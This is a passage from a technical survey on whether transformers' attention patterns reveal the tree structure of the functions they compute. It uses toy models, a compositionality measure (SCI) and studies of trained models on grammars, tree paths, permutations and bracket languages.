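| *are delicious* depends on | *are*, *delicious* | *are*, *delicious* | All four words |
| *apples are* depends on | *red*, *apples*, *are* | All four words | All four words |

The "both" model is the clean case described at the beginning. The span *apples are* isn't a constituent, and its vector depends on a word outside it.

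In the "function only" model, head A adds a quarter of each of the four words to *apples*. Head B multiplies everything it collects by −½, so it subtracts a quarter each of *are* and *delicious*. The outside words cancel, leaving a quarter each of *red* and *apples*.

With the other phrase hidden, head A adds half of *red* and half of *apples*, and head B, which can attend only to those two words, subtracts a quarter of each. The result is the same as before, so the SCI of *red apples* is exactly 0. Three quarters of the attention in layer 1 crosses the boundary between the phrases, but none of it affects the phrase vectors. Weighted lengths wouldn't reveal this either, because they don't account for cancellation. The proof by Wen and colleagues that bracket strings don't require structured attention covers even uniform attention in the second layer.

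In the "neither" model, a quarter of the vector for *red apples* comes from *are* and *delicious*. Every other two-word span depends just as much on the words outside it, so nothing singles out *red apples* over *apples are*.

The choice of which layer to read can change the result. Murty and colleagues add up final-layer vectors, and by that layer of the "both" model, the vector for *delicious* contains information from all four words. Their method therefore gives *are delicious* an SCI of 0.15 instead of 0. An exact search would also return (((red apples) are) delicious), as it does for any left-to-right model, even though the attention follows a different tree perfectly. A tester who compares attention with function should state the layer at which each phrase was complete and read the phrase's vector at that layer.

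### Attention that never leaves the phrase

Suppose attention is tree-shaped when the words of each constituent attend only to one another in every sentence that contains the constituent. This must hold in every head and in every layer up to the one where the tester reads the constituent's vector. The words may also attend to a start marker, provided the marker never collects information from other words.

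Under this strict definition, the cell is empty. The argument below follows from the definitions and the theorem about SCI, but it isn't a published proof.

1. Attention is the only mechanism that brings in information from other positions, as Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, point out for language models. An outside word can therefore affect a constituent only through a chain of attention steps that ends at one of the constituent's words.
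2. No such chain exists. At some step it would have to cross into the constituent, which would require a word inside to attend to a word outside.
3. Outside words can't change the attention weights inside the constituent either. Each weight is a share of a total over all the visible tokens, and a masked token drops out of that total.
4. Hiding the outside words therefore changes nothing, so the constituent's vector in the sentence equals its context-free vector, and its SCI is 0.
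5. By the SCI theorem, some recursive network then reproduces every phrase vector exactly.

The third step is easy to overlook. Barbero and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a change to one token's input can affect another token's final vector:

sensitivity ≤ Cᴸ × Σ (product of the attention weights along a chain), summed over all chains

L is the number of layers, and C is the most that any layer can magnify a change. Each weight is a sum over all the heads, plus a term for the token's existing vector. If every chain from an outside word contains a weight of zero, the limit is zero. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) extends this kind of limit to any two tokens at any two layers, which is needed for phrases read partway through the network.

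However, both results treat the attention weights as fixed, although the words determine them. Suppose an outside word has a zero value vector but takes half of the attention that *apples* would otherwise give to *red*. The outside word contributes no content, but *apples* receives half as much from *red*, so its vector points in a different direction. The strict definition excludes this case because it forbids attention to outside words, whatever their value vectors.

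The last step of the argument works only if a phrase's position in the sentence doesn't affect its vector. With the original transformer's position vectors, *red apples* gets one vector at the start of a sentence and another at the end, even if no outside word affects it. A recursive network can't match both vectors, and SCI doesn't detect the difference because hiding the context doesn't move the phrase. The model in *Transformer Grammars* meets the condition because the only positional information its attention uses is the difference in depth between two tokens in the tree.

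The definition should also require the words within each phrase to exchange information. Otherwise an encoder that ignores context would satisfy it for every tree.

The bigger limitation is that the result doesn't extend well to models that only come close to the strict definition. Without a mask, the softmax gives every visible token some weight, so an ordinary trained model never satisfies the definition exactly. The limit on sensitivity then depends on C raised to the number of layers. In a 12-layer model with C = 2, that factor is 4,096. Even if the products along all the chains from an outside word added up to only 0.001, the limit would be about 4, which allows a large effect. The real effect may be much smaller, but the tester would have to measure it.

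### Attention whose largest weights form a tree

Studies of trained models use a looser standard. Htut and colleagues, for example, extracted spanning trees from single heads. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) likewise builds a phrase tree for each head, and adds a bias towards right-branching trees.

*Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* criticizes the assumption that a head gives every linked pair of words more attention weight than every unlinked pair. Even if a head did this, the transformer might not compute a tree-structured function, because unlinked pairs could still have weights above zero, and the assumption doesn't limit the value vectors or what happens in other heads and layers.

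A model can meet this looser standard in at least three ways while its phrase vectors depend on context. The toy examples come from the definitions, though published work supports parts of each.

A word that gets little attention can still contribute a lot to the output if its value vector is long. Suppose *apples* gives 0.95 of its attention to *red*, whose value vector has length 1, and 0.05 to *delicious*, whose value vector has length 40. *Red* contributes 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and *delicious* contributes 0.05 × 40 = 2.0. The attention pattern follows the tree almost perfectly, but *delicious*, which is outside the phrase *red apples*, contributes more than twice as much as *red*, which is inside it. If the "both" model had these numbers, the SCI of *red apples* would rise from 0 to 0.26.

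*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) makes the same point with a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, and finds that tokens with little attention in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors than others. A ratio of 40 to 1 may still be extreme. In the BERT head where lengths varied most, Kobayashi and colleagues found a range from 0.96 to 12.66, or about 13 to 1. At that ratio, the outside word, with its weight of 0.05, would contribute 0.66 against the inside word's 0.95, which is still substantial. The outside word contributes more than the inside one only when its vector is more than 19 times as long.

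*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* also reports that a GPT-2 model trained with all its value vectors scaled to the same length learned almost as well as an ordinary one. Attention weights would be easier to interpret in such a model, although the output matrix could still stretch some vectors more than others.

A tree in one head isn't enough, because outside words can also enter through a second head in the same layer. They can also enter through another layer. *Tree Transformer* (2019) shows attention maps from an ordinary transformer, averaged over the heads in each layer. In the first layer, words attend mostly to their neighbours, which the paper interprets as hierarchical structure. By the third layer, they attend to other words "at will".

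Checking every route by eye isn't realistic. In a 12-layer model, a four-word sentence has about 4.2 million routes from one given word to another, even before counting the heads separately.

These two cases rely on attention outside the tree, which a more thorough test would catch. But information can also travel *down* the tree, and then no attention needs to leave it. Take the "both" model and add a third layer in which *apples* attends to *delicious*:

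| Layer | Attention | What the attending word then holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *apples* attends to *red* | *red*, *apples* |
| 1 | *delicious* attends to *are* | *are*, *delicious* |
| 2 | *delicious* attends to *apples* | All four words |
| 3 | *apples* attends to *delicious* | All four words |

The model uses only three links between words: *red–apples*, *are–delicious* and *apples–delicious*. These are exactly the links in the Universal Dependencies tree for this sentence, so every head in every layer would score 100 percent against it. Yet after layer 3, the vectors of both two-word phrases depend on the whole sentence. The SCI of *red apples* is 0.08, and it would approach 0.33 if layer 3 amplified what it moved.

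Sending information down the tree can help a model predict hidden words. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) studies text generated from a grammar that assigns a probability to each way of building a phrase. The inside–outside algorithm, a standard method for such grammars, first works upwards, calculating how likely each type of phrase is to produce the words of a span. It then works downwards, calculating how well each type fits the rest of the sentence. Zhao and colleagues prove that this algorithm is optimal for filling in hidden words in such text, and construct a transformer that does the upward pass in its first layers and the downward pass in its later ones. Training a model to fill in words can therefore reward phrase vectors that depend on context.

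The downward calculation may not be visible as a separate set of layers. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers whose attention mirrors the tree behind the data, and showed that a network can do the downward calculation while still working upwards.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Transformers with Recursively Composed Multi-grained Representations*, built a network that works in both directions. The layers they add to a transformer combine spans from the bottom up, then update each span from the top down with information from its parents and siblings. They designed it this way so that each span's vector would include its context, because earlier tree-structured networks never passed information across a span's boundary.

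*Transformer Grammars* uses a mask to force attention to follow the tree. When a phrase ends, the model combines it into one vector, and later words can attend to the phrase only through that vector. In *the blue bird sings*, the word *sings* attends to the vector for *the blue bird*. In the next layer, the model builds the verb phrase from *sings*, which already holds information about the subject. Sartran and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from strict bottom-up composition. They argue that training discourages the model from relying on it, because a later word that needs information from outside the phrase can get it more directly. Their argument is plausible, but they base it on training incentives rather than measurements of the phrase vectors.

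The best defence of Murty and colleagues is that they meant something like the strict definition, in which information only moves up the tree, but they don't define topological tree-structure precisely enough to tell. They also treat functional fit as a matter of degree, so a slight dependence on context wouldn't put a model in the disputed cell. But a model can meet the looser standard and still depend heavily on context, so a tree read from its attention weights doesn't establish the functional claim.

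### Two trees in one model

A model with both properties may have them for different trees. Under the strict definition, this can happen only if several trees tie for the lowest total SCI, because a tree whose constituents attention never leaves has a total SCI of 0, the lowest possible value.

Addition shows how ties arise. To add 2 + 3 + 4 + 5, a model might combine 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, then add the two results, so its attention follows a balanced tree. But a recursive network that added the numbers one at a time from the left would also get 14. The answer is compatible with all five ways of grouping the numbers, even though the attention follows only one. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found signs of this balanced grouping in transformers that had learned to combine a series of reorderings, where the grouping doesn't affect the result either.

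With the looser standard, the two trees can disagree outright. In this invented layer, *red* and *delicious* have value vectors of length 10, while *apples* and *are* have value vectors of length 0. As before, the weights and these lengths depend only on position.

| Word | Attends to | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| *red* | *apples* (1.0) | Nothing |
| *apples* | *are* (0.9), *red* (0.1) | *red*, at length 1 |
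| *are* | *apples* (0.9), *delicious* (0.1) | *delicious*, at length 1 |
| *delicious* | *are* (1.0) | Nothing |

*Apples* and *are* have the strongest mutual attention, so a tester who joins the closest words first would group them. But the information moves from *red* to *apples* and from *delicious* to *are*. The vectors for *red apples* and *are delicious* depend only on their own words, while the vector for *apples are* depends on all four. The phrase vectors therefore follow the grammar-book tree, while the largest attention weights follow a different one. Measuring the weighted lengths would resolve the disagreement, because the zero vectors would contribute nothing.

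This layer also shows a weakness of testing by hiding words. Replacing *are* and *delicious* would leave the vector for *red apples* unchanged, but hiding them makes *apples* attend only to *red*, which gives an SCI of about 0.07 instead of 0. That is still much lower than the 0.29 for *apples are*, but a tester who gets a small nonzero SCI should try replacing the outside words before concluding that they matter.

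### What to conclude from each pair of results

If the attention forms a tree but the phrase vectors don't fit one, the most useful next step is to find the layers where words outside the phrase affect its vector. A tester can replace one outside word and measure how far the phrase's vector moves after each layer. Barbero and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 7B, changing a single word, such as *greatest* to *best*, and measuring the effect on every token throughout the model. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker, so a tester should leave it in place.

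Once the tester knows the layer, they can block one head at a time to find which head is responsible. If the attention there seems to stay within the phrase, they may find a small weight on a long vector by checking the weighted lengths. If the information arrives along one of the tree's own links, as in the three-layer example, blocking only the downward direction should make the phrase independent of its context again.

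In the table below, phrase vectors "fit a tree" if the best tree has a low total SCI and a high tree score. Attention "forms a tree" if its largest weights give a tree that clearly beats the baselines, which is a looser standard.

| Phrase vectors | Attention | What one may conclude | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a tree | Forms the same tree | The functional claim holds, and attention is consistent with it. Other routes may still do the work. | Delete attention outside the tree in every head and layer, and compare with the same deletion for wrong trees |
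| Fit a tree | Forms a different tree | The functional claim holds for the first tree only. The large weights may carry little information, or the two trees may be tied. | Rebuild the attention tree from weighted lengths, and compare the total SCI of both trees |
| Fit a tree | Forms no tree | The functional claim holds, but the attention pattern doesn't show how the model builds its phrases. | Swap a phrase's vector between two inputs to see whether later layers use it |
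| Fit every tree about equally well | Any result | The words hardly affect one another, or the grouping makes no difference. There is no evidence for a particular tree. | Replace one word and check whether the other words' vectors change |
| Don't fit a tree | Forms a tree | Some of the attention follows a tree, but the functional claim has no support. The results don't contradict each other. | Read each phrase at an earlier layer, then trace where outside words enter |
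| Don't fit a tree | Forms no tree | There is no evidence for either claim at the layers and heads tested. The model may still have a structure that the tests missed. | Run both tests on a model built to follow a known tree, to check that they can detect one |

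## Trained models whose attention follows a tree

The toy models above had hand-picked weights. In four studies, trained transformers developed attention that at least partly follows a tree. All four used artificial tasks, so the researchers knew which tree to look for. All four also include evidence that doesn't depend on attention. Two use the models' outputs and probes, and the other two also swap internal vectors, which makes their conclusions firmer.

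### Filling in symbols generated by a tree

Garnier-Brun and colleagues generated sequences from a binary tree. Their procedure starts with one of four symbols at the root, picks a pair of children with probabilities that depend on the parent, and repeats this for each child. After four rounds there are 16 symbols at the bottom. Each pair of children can come from only one parent symbol, so anyone who knows the rules and sees all 16 symbols can work out the whole tree. The transformer sees only the bottom row, and in the main task it has to predict a hidden symbol in that row.

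The best possible predictions come from belief propagation, an algorithm that passes messages along the branches of a tree. Each message gives the relative support for every possible symbol at a node, based on the evidence on one side of that node.

For example, a two-level tree might use only two symbols, A and B. A parent A produces AA 90 percent of the time and AB 10 percent, while a parent B produces BB 90 percent of the time and BA 10 percent. The root is equally likely to be A or B. The sequence is ? A B B, with the first symbol hidden.

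1. The right-hand pair, BB, can only come from a B, so the message going up from that side is "certainly B".
2. The two nodes below the root must then be AB or BB. A root A produces AB with probability 0.1, and a root B produces BB with probability 0.9.
3. The message going down to the left-hand node is therefore 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.
4. If that node is A, the left-hand pair must be AA, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If it is B, the pair must be BA, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

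The hidden symbol is equally likely to be A or B. Its neighbour alone would make A 90 percent likely, and the sequence ? A A A would make A about 99 percent likely. The distant pair therefore has a large effect, and its evidence reaches the hidden symbol only by going up to the root and back down.

To find out how much of the hierarchy a model uses, Garnier-Brun and colleagues removed levels from the data, a procedure they call filtering. At filtering level k, the generator draws the nodes k levels below the root independently, given the root. Each of these nodes keeps its original probabilities, and the tree below them is unchanged. With k = 0 the hierarchy is complete. With k = 4 the generator draws all 16 symbols independently, given the root. For values in between, the symbols form blocks of 2^(4−k), each generated by its own subtree.

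Each level of filtering has its own version of belief propagation, and these versions give different predictions. In the two-level example, the version for fully filtered data treats the two Bs as separate clues about the root rather than as a pair with one parent, and gives A a probability of only 18 percent. A model's predictions can therefore show which levels of the tree it uses.

The transformers trained on the full hierarchy came very close to the full algorithm's probabilities. The match was looser, but still good, on sequences of random symbols. A model trained at one filtering level and tested at another had the same accuracy as the algorithm for the training level, even though that algorithm was no longer the best one for the test. During training, the model's predictions first resembled those of the algorithm for the most heavily filtered data, then came to reflect the other levels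 one at a time. These results, which don't rely on attention patterns, are good evidence about the function the models compute.

The model had four layers with one head each, and the researchers averaged its attention maps over 10,000 inputs. On fully filtered data, attention was nearly uniform. With k = 3, symbols attended mostly to their neighbours, and as k fell, they attended within larger blocks. On the full hierarchy, each layer's attention covered larger blocks than the last, as one would expect if the model combines pairs, then pairs of pairs.

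Probes gave similar results. For each layer, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained small networks to predict a symbol's ancestors from its vector. The probes predicted ancestors well up to the same height as the layer, and higher ones less well. In models trained on filtered data, the probes found ancestors only up to the level where the filtering began, so they probably hadn't just learned the tree themselves.

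The attention maps show the upward pass much more clearly than the downward one. Straightforward belief propagation on this tree would need eight layers, four up and four down, but the trained model has four. Garnier-Brun and colleagues built a transformer by hand that runs both passes together and finishes in four layers by storing extra numbers at each token. They say it isn't an exact account of what the trained model does. Since the trained model's predictions use evidence from the whole sequence, SCI measured at its last layer would probably be high, despite the tree-like attention.

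Some results also suggest that the attention didn't have to look like this. In another task, where the model had to name the root, three-layer models did about as well as four-layer models. The attention maps for that task contained blocks of the right sizes, and the predictions again agreed with belief propagation, but the researchers couldn't clearly match layers to levels. They didn't block any attention to test its effect.

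It also matters that the filtering experiments tested for one particular tree, because the claim that a model does belief propagation means little unless it specifies the graph. Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, proves that every transformer with sigmoid activations, even one with random weights, performs a weighted form of belief propagation, one round per layer, on a graph defined by its own weights.

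### Grammars with changing tree shapes

In that study the tree had the same shape for every sequence, so a head could follow it using position alone. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used grammars whose trees change shape from one string to the next. The grammars have seven levels, and each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the level below, so strings can be up to 729 tokens long. The hardest grammars have only three symbols at each level under the root, so a short run of tokens could belong to many phrases.

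The textbook way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, the general method behind the chart parsing described earlier. Let DP(i, j, a) be true if the tokens after position i, up to and including position j, can form a phrase of type a. If the grammar has a rule that turns a into b followed by c, then

DP(k, i, b) and DP(i, j, c) together imply DP(k, j, a)

Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer models of the GPT-2 design to predict each next token, without ever showing them a tree. They then trained linear probes on the last layer to name the phrases that contain each token. These are the accuracies on the hardest grammar, in percent:

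| Model | Level just above the tokens | Next level up | Next | Next | Level just below the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 design | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2 with fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa, trained to fill in hidden tokens | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

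In the GPT models, a probe could identify a phrase from the vectors at or right next to its last token. This is a natural place to store the information, because a left-to-right model hasn't processed the whole phrase before then. DeBERTa did worse near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually fill in a hidden token from the 20 or so tokens around it, so working out the largest phrases would help it little. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used sequences of only 16 symbols, which may be why their models did learn the top of the tree.

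The raw attention weights depended mainly on the distance between two tokens. This could create a false pattern, since phrase ends might get a lot of attention just because they tend to lie at popular distances. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore subtracted the average:

corrected weight = attention weight − the head's average weight at that distance

For example, if a head gives an average weight of 0.05 to tokens six places back, and a phrase end six places back gets 0.12, the phrase end's corrected weight is 0.07. After this correction, phrase ends still got more attention than the tokens beside them. The effect was strongest when the attending token also ended a phrase, and it was stronger for the nearest phrase ends than for more distant ones.

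Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the models use something like dynamic programming. Suppose tokens 1 to 3 form a phrase b and tokens 4 to 6 form a phrase c. The models store the type of b near token 3 and the type of c near token 6. To work out that b and c together make an a, a model has to move information from token 3 to token 6, which is the kind of link the heads favour. Generating text also requires tracking which symbols may come next. This involves links between phrase ends at different levels, which also got extra attention. The combined links don't form a single tree, since one token can attend to the ends of several earlier phrases.

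The model with fixed attention makes this inference less secure. Each of its layers has eight heads that always average over the last 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 tokens, whatever the string says. Its attention can't favour phrase ends, yet the table shows that its vectors encode the phrases as well as those of the model with relative positions. Its next-token probabilities on the hardest grammar were also closer to the true ones than those of the standard GPT-2 design. The average gap, measured by KL divergence, was 0.0011 for fixed attention, 0.0046 for the standard design and 0.0004 for relative positions. (The fixed-attention model had somewhat longer vectors, which may have helped.)

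Attention to phrase boundaries may improve a model, but a transformer can learn most of these grammars without it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, and they didn't test whether blocking boundary attention in a trained model made its predictions worse. They have strong evidence that the vectors encode phrases, but only suggestive evidence that boundary attention produces this encoding.

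### What parsing costs a transformer

Two constructions prove that a transformer can run a parsing algorithm, but not that training produces one that does. Zhao and colleagues built a parser that carries out the inside–outside algorithm and needs 2L − 1 layers for sentences of up to L words. In the bottom-up pass, the first layer handles spans of two words, and each later layer handles spans one word longer. Each token in layer ℓ attends only to the tokens exactly ℓ places away. The attention is therefore the same for every sentence of a given length and shows no tree, even though the network computes the probability of every possible phrase.

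The exact version needs about 50 layers with 1,600 heads each, and 80,000 numbers per token, for a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank and an average sentence of 25 words. The smaller BERT model has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per token. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of heads per layer to 15 by keeping only the most common phrase types and compressing the calculation. This lowered F1 from 78.8 to 71.3, still far above the right-branching baseline of under 40. They also trained models on text generated from the grammar, and probes of these models recovered approximate trees and estimates of the algorithm's span probabilities. This suggests that trained models do some approximate parsing, but a probe can't show that they follow this particular algorithm.

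*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction with fewer layers. It covers grammars in which every branch has the same depth d and all the rules for a given symbol have the same length. It uses d transformer layers, each of which combines groups of symbols into their parents one level up, followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers that compute which words can come next. For example, a grammar with six levels of rules and three symbols per rule produces strings of 729 tokens. For these strings, this construction would need 6 transformer layers and 37 feed-forward layers, while the one by Zhao and colleagues would need 1,457 layers.

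The shallower network has to be wider. Attention again depends only on position, so each layer needs a separate head for every possible tree shape. If each node can have two or three children, there are 12 shapes with two levels, 1,872 with three and about 6.6 billion with four. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't tight for real text like the Penn Treebank.

They also say that their heads mirror the patterns that Allen-Zhu and Li found, but this is only partly true. Each head in the construction follows one fixed tree regardless of the words. In the trained models, the boundary attention changes with the phrases, which is why it remains after the correction for distance.

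### Climbing a tree given in the prompt

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, went further by intervening in the model. Each prompt lists the edges of a 16-node binary tree as parent-child pairs, then names a goal at the end of a branch, and finally the root. The model, which has six layers with one attention head each, has to write out the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

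The model starts from the goal and works back to the root. Every node has only one parent, so this is easier than starting from the root and having to choose a branch at every fork. If the path is 3 → 8 → 5 → 12, the model starts at 12 and moves to 5, then 8, then 3.

1. Layer 1 copies the parent in each edge into the vector of the child token. It also copies the goal, 12, into the vector of the last token in the prompt.
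2. In layer 2, the last token attends to the edge that leads to 12 and picks up its parent, 5.
3. In layer 3, it attends to the edge that leads to 5 and picks up 8.
4. In layer 4, it attends to the edge that leads to 8 and picks up 3, which is where the path starts. The next step is therefore 8.

Six layers allow the model to climb five edges, since it needs the first layer for preparation.

To check this account, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which swaps internal vectors that should be interchangeable if the account is right. If the head in layer 3 only writes down the node two edges above the goal, its output can be replaced with its output for any other tree that has an 8 in that place. They measured how much of the model's performance survived:

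share recovered = (loss after swapping − loss of random guessing) / (original loss − loss of random guessing)

For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100 percent of its performance. On longer paths, the account still held for the first four layers. But swapping the outputs of the last two layers made the model give wrong answers with high confidence, so the heads in those layers must do something else on longer paths.

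On longer paths, the model also uses tokens whose information it doesn't need, such as commas. At these positions, it climbs at the same time from other nodes, then joins the partial paths at the last token. Replacing the vectors at these positions with ones from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little on paths of five and a significant effect on longer ones. The last two layers also apply a rule of thumb, favouring children of the current node that have children of their own.

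This is the clearest case of the four. Each head puts nearly all its attention on one token at a time, so the route is easy to read, and the swaps confirm what the heads do. But the links between tokens don't form the tree in the prompt. From the second layer on, the last token attends to one edge after another, so its links form a star. The tree appears only once the tester works out which edge each token stands for, so extracting a spanning tree from the attention weights would not have recovered it.

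The study also isn't evidence for or against the functional claim, because the model looks up parents and never combines parts into a whole. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled lists of edges but analysed only prompts that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards. Their prompts also use one token for a node when it is a parent and another when it is a child, which makes the lookup easier than it would be in ordinary text.

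### Combining permutations

A permutation reorders a set of objects. Li and colleagues trained language models to read a list of permutations and give the order of the objects after each one. Each list contained 100 permutations of either three or five objects.

Instead of applying the permutations one at a time from left to right, an associative scan can first combine neighbours and then combine the results. This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result. The table shows a scan over four permutations of the objects ABC.

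| Position | Permutation | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Current order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two | Swap the first two | Swap the first two | BAC |
| 2 | Swap the last two | 1–2: move the first to the end | 1–2: move the first to the end | BCA |
| 3 | Swap the first two | 2–3: move the last to the front | 1–3: swap the first and last | CBA |
| 4 | Move the first to the end | 3–4: swap the last two | 1–4: swap the first two | BAC |

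In layer 1, each position combines its permutation with the one before it. In layer 2, it combines the result with the result from two places back, and a third layer would reach four places back. The answer at position 4 therefore comes from a balanced tree that groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, even though the task is stated as a sequence of steps. The answer at position 3 comes from a different tree, which groups 2 with 3 and then combines that pair with 1.

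Li and colleagues tested for this with prefix patching. They took two lists that differ only in the first permutation and ran the model on the second list. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors at the first few positions with those from the first list, then checked whether the final answer changed to match. The number of positions they have to replace depends on the algorithm. For a list of eight permutations it would be:

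| Algorithm | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Associative scan | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In a scan, position 4 holds the combined effect of the first four permutations after layer 2, and the last position reads it from there in layer 3. By then, replacing only the first three positions would not affect the answer. A method that handled the whole list at once would show a jump from 1 to 8 instead of a steady doubling.

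In some of the trained models, the number doubled from layer to layer, as it would in a scan. The maximum list length at which probes could recover the current order also grew roughly exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model worked one step at a time.

In these models, attention became sparse in the later layers. For three example inputs, the researchers drew only the links with weights above 0.95 that were among the strongest at both ends and led to the final answer. The links looked like a tree, with wider gaps in each successive layer. Some were redundant or crossed each other, and the researchers suspect that several trees overlap, as they do in the table. This picture is weak evidence by itself, and much less convincing than the patching results, because such strict selection would make many attention patterns look sparse.

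Other models learned a different mechanism, sometimes when only the order of the training examples had changed. A permutation is odd or even depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps of two objects. The final result is odd if the list contains an odd number of odd permutations, so a model can work out whether it is odd or even in a few layers without tracking the order of the list. In the example, the three swaps are odd, and moving the first object to the end is even because it takes two swaps. With three odd permutations, the result must be odd, which rules out three of the six possible orders of the objects. These models used a scan for the rest of the answer.

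The attention in these models also differed, with some early heads attending mostly to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of list lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The best heads scored 90.1 percent with three objects and 83.6 percent with five. In the models that used only the scan, no head scored above 3.3 and 5.9 percent, respectively. These parity heads pick out a type of token and don't follow a tree. The models that used only the scan tended to do better on longer lists.

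Li and colleagues warn that their patching and probing signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms they describe. A model that uses a scan must show the doubling pattern, but so would one that collected the permutations over ever longer stretches and combined them only at the end. Probing recovered the combined result in earlier layers for shorter lists, which is evidence against this alternative, but others may remain.

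### How depth limits the tree

The models probably learned a balanced tree because they had too few layers to go through the permutations one at a time. That would take about 100 layers for 100 permutations, and the model in the main experiments has 12. A scan over n permutations takes about log₂ n layers, so 7 are enough for 100 permutations, since 2⁷ = 128.

With a fixed number of layers, even a scan would fail on a long enough list. For three objects, a cleverer method can handle lists of any length in a fixed number of layers, although the trained models didn't use it. Whether such a method exists for five objects depends on whether two classes of problems from the theory of computation, TC0 and NC1, are the same. TC0 contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve if their gates can count how many of their inputs are on. NC1 contains the problems that circuits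 of simple two-input gates can solve if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, and the standard conjecture is that NC1 is larger.

Theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in TC0. Tracking five objects and evaluating nested formulas of true and false values are both among the hardest problems in NC1. So no such transformer can evaluate formulas of every depth unless TC0 and NC1 are equal. This limit applies to both hand-built evaluators and trained models. A particular model could still handle every formula up to some depth, just as the path-finding model could climb five edges and needed other methods beyond that.

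A transformer can get around the limit by reusing layers. In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer can check whether a string of length N fits any given context-free grammar, the general kind used in the studies above, if it repeats some of its layers about log N times and has enough blank tokens for working space. Their algorithm cuts the string's tree near the middle, into a phrase and a larger phrase with a gap in it, and handles both at the same time. Going up one level per repetition would be too slow, because the tree can have almost as many levels as the string has tokens.

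The same method works for arithmetic. In 1 + (2 × (3 + (4 × 5))), one part of the network can work out that the inner piece, 3 + (4 × 5), equals 23, while another part simplifies the outer piece to 1 + 2x, where x stands for the inner piece's value. Substituting 23 for x gives 47. The network can split each piece again in the same way, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the formula's length.

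The main drawback is the number of blank tokens needed as working space. For grammars in general, it grows with N⁶, which is 64 million for a 20-word sentence, ignoring constant factors. If every string has at most one parse, N³ is enough, or 8,000 for the same sentence, but the number of repetitions then grows with the square of log N. In experiments, models with repeated layers and blank tokens often did better than ordinary ones. The largest gains, of 4 to 8 percentage points, came on harder languages such as brackets of two types.

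An outer piece with a gap isn't a constituent, or even an unbroken span. If a trained model used this method on deeply nested input, its attention could form a balanced tree that matches neither the grammar's tree nor the order of the words. Anyone testing a model on such input should therefore compare its attention with balanced groupings as well as with the grammar's tree before concluding that the attention has no structure.

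## Trained models whose attention does not show the structure they compute

Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed-attention model encoded the phrases of its strings even though its attention couldn't depend on them. The researchers had imposed that attention pattern, but ordinary training can also produce a model that handles nested structure well while its attention shows little sign of it. The main evidence comes from one study of bracket strings and another of simple English sentences.

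### The stack-like pattern

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer to list every bracket that could come next in a Dyck string. When each string began with a start token, one head in the second layer seemed to act as a stack. Each open bracket attended to itself, and each closing bracket attended to the last open bracket still unmatched, or to the start token if there was none.

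They called a model's attention compatible with a stack if, at every closing bracket that left other brackets open, at least one head put its largest weight on the correct bracket. With the start token, compatibility was perfect at the lengths used in training, up to 50 brackets. Without the start token, the same study that first reported the pattern found almost zero compatibility for strings with two bracket types, even at lengths where the model's accuracy was close to perfect.

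Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, explained how such a pattern could work. The first layer of their hand-built transformer computes each token's depth, and in the second layer each token attends to the latest open bracket at its own depth. In `[()`, the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so the `)` attends to the `[`.

Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary training usually finds this solution. They first proved that a model doesn't need it.

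### How matched brackets cancel

A model can ignore a completed pair of brackets by giving it no attention, or it can attend to both brackets and let their contributions cancel.

In the prefix `[(()[]`, the first two brackets are still open. Suppose the second layer gives equal weight to all seven tokens, including the start token. The value vectors have one slot for every combination of bracket type and depth. An opening bracket puts 1 in its own slot, and a closing bracket puts −1 in its partner's slot. The table simplifies the construction in the proof and leaves out the slots that stay empty.

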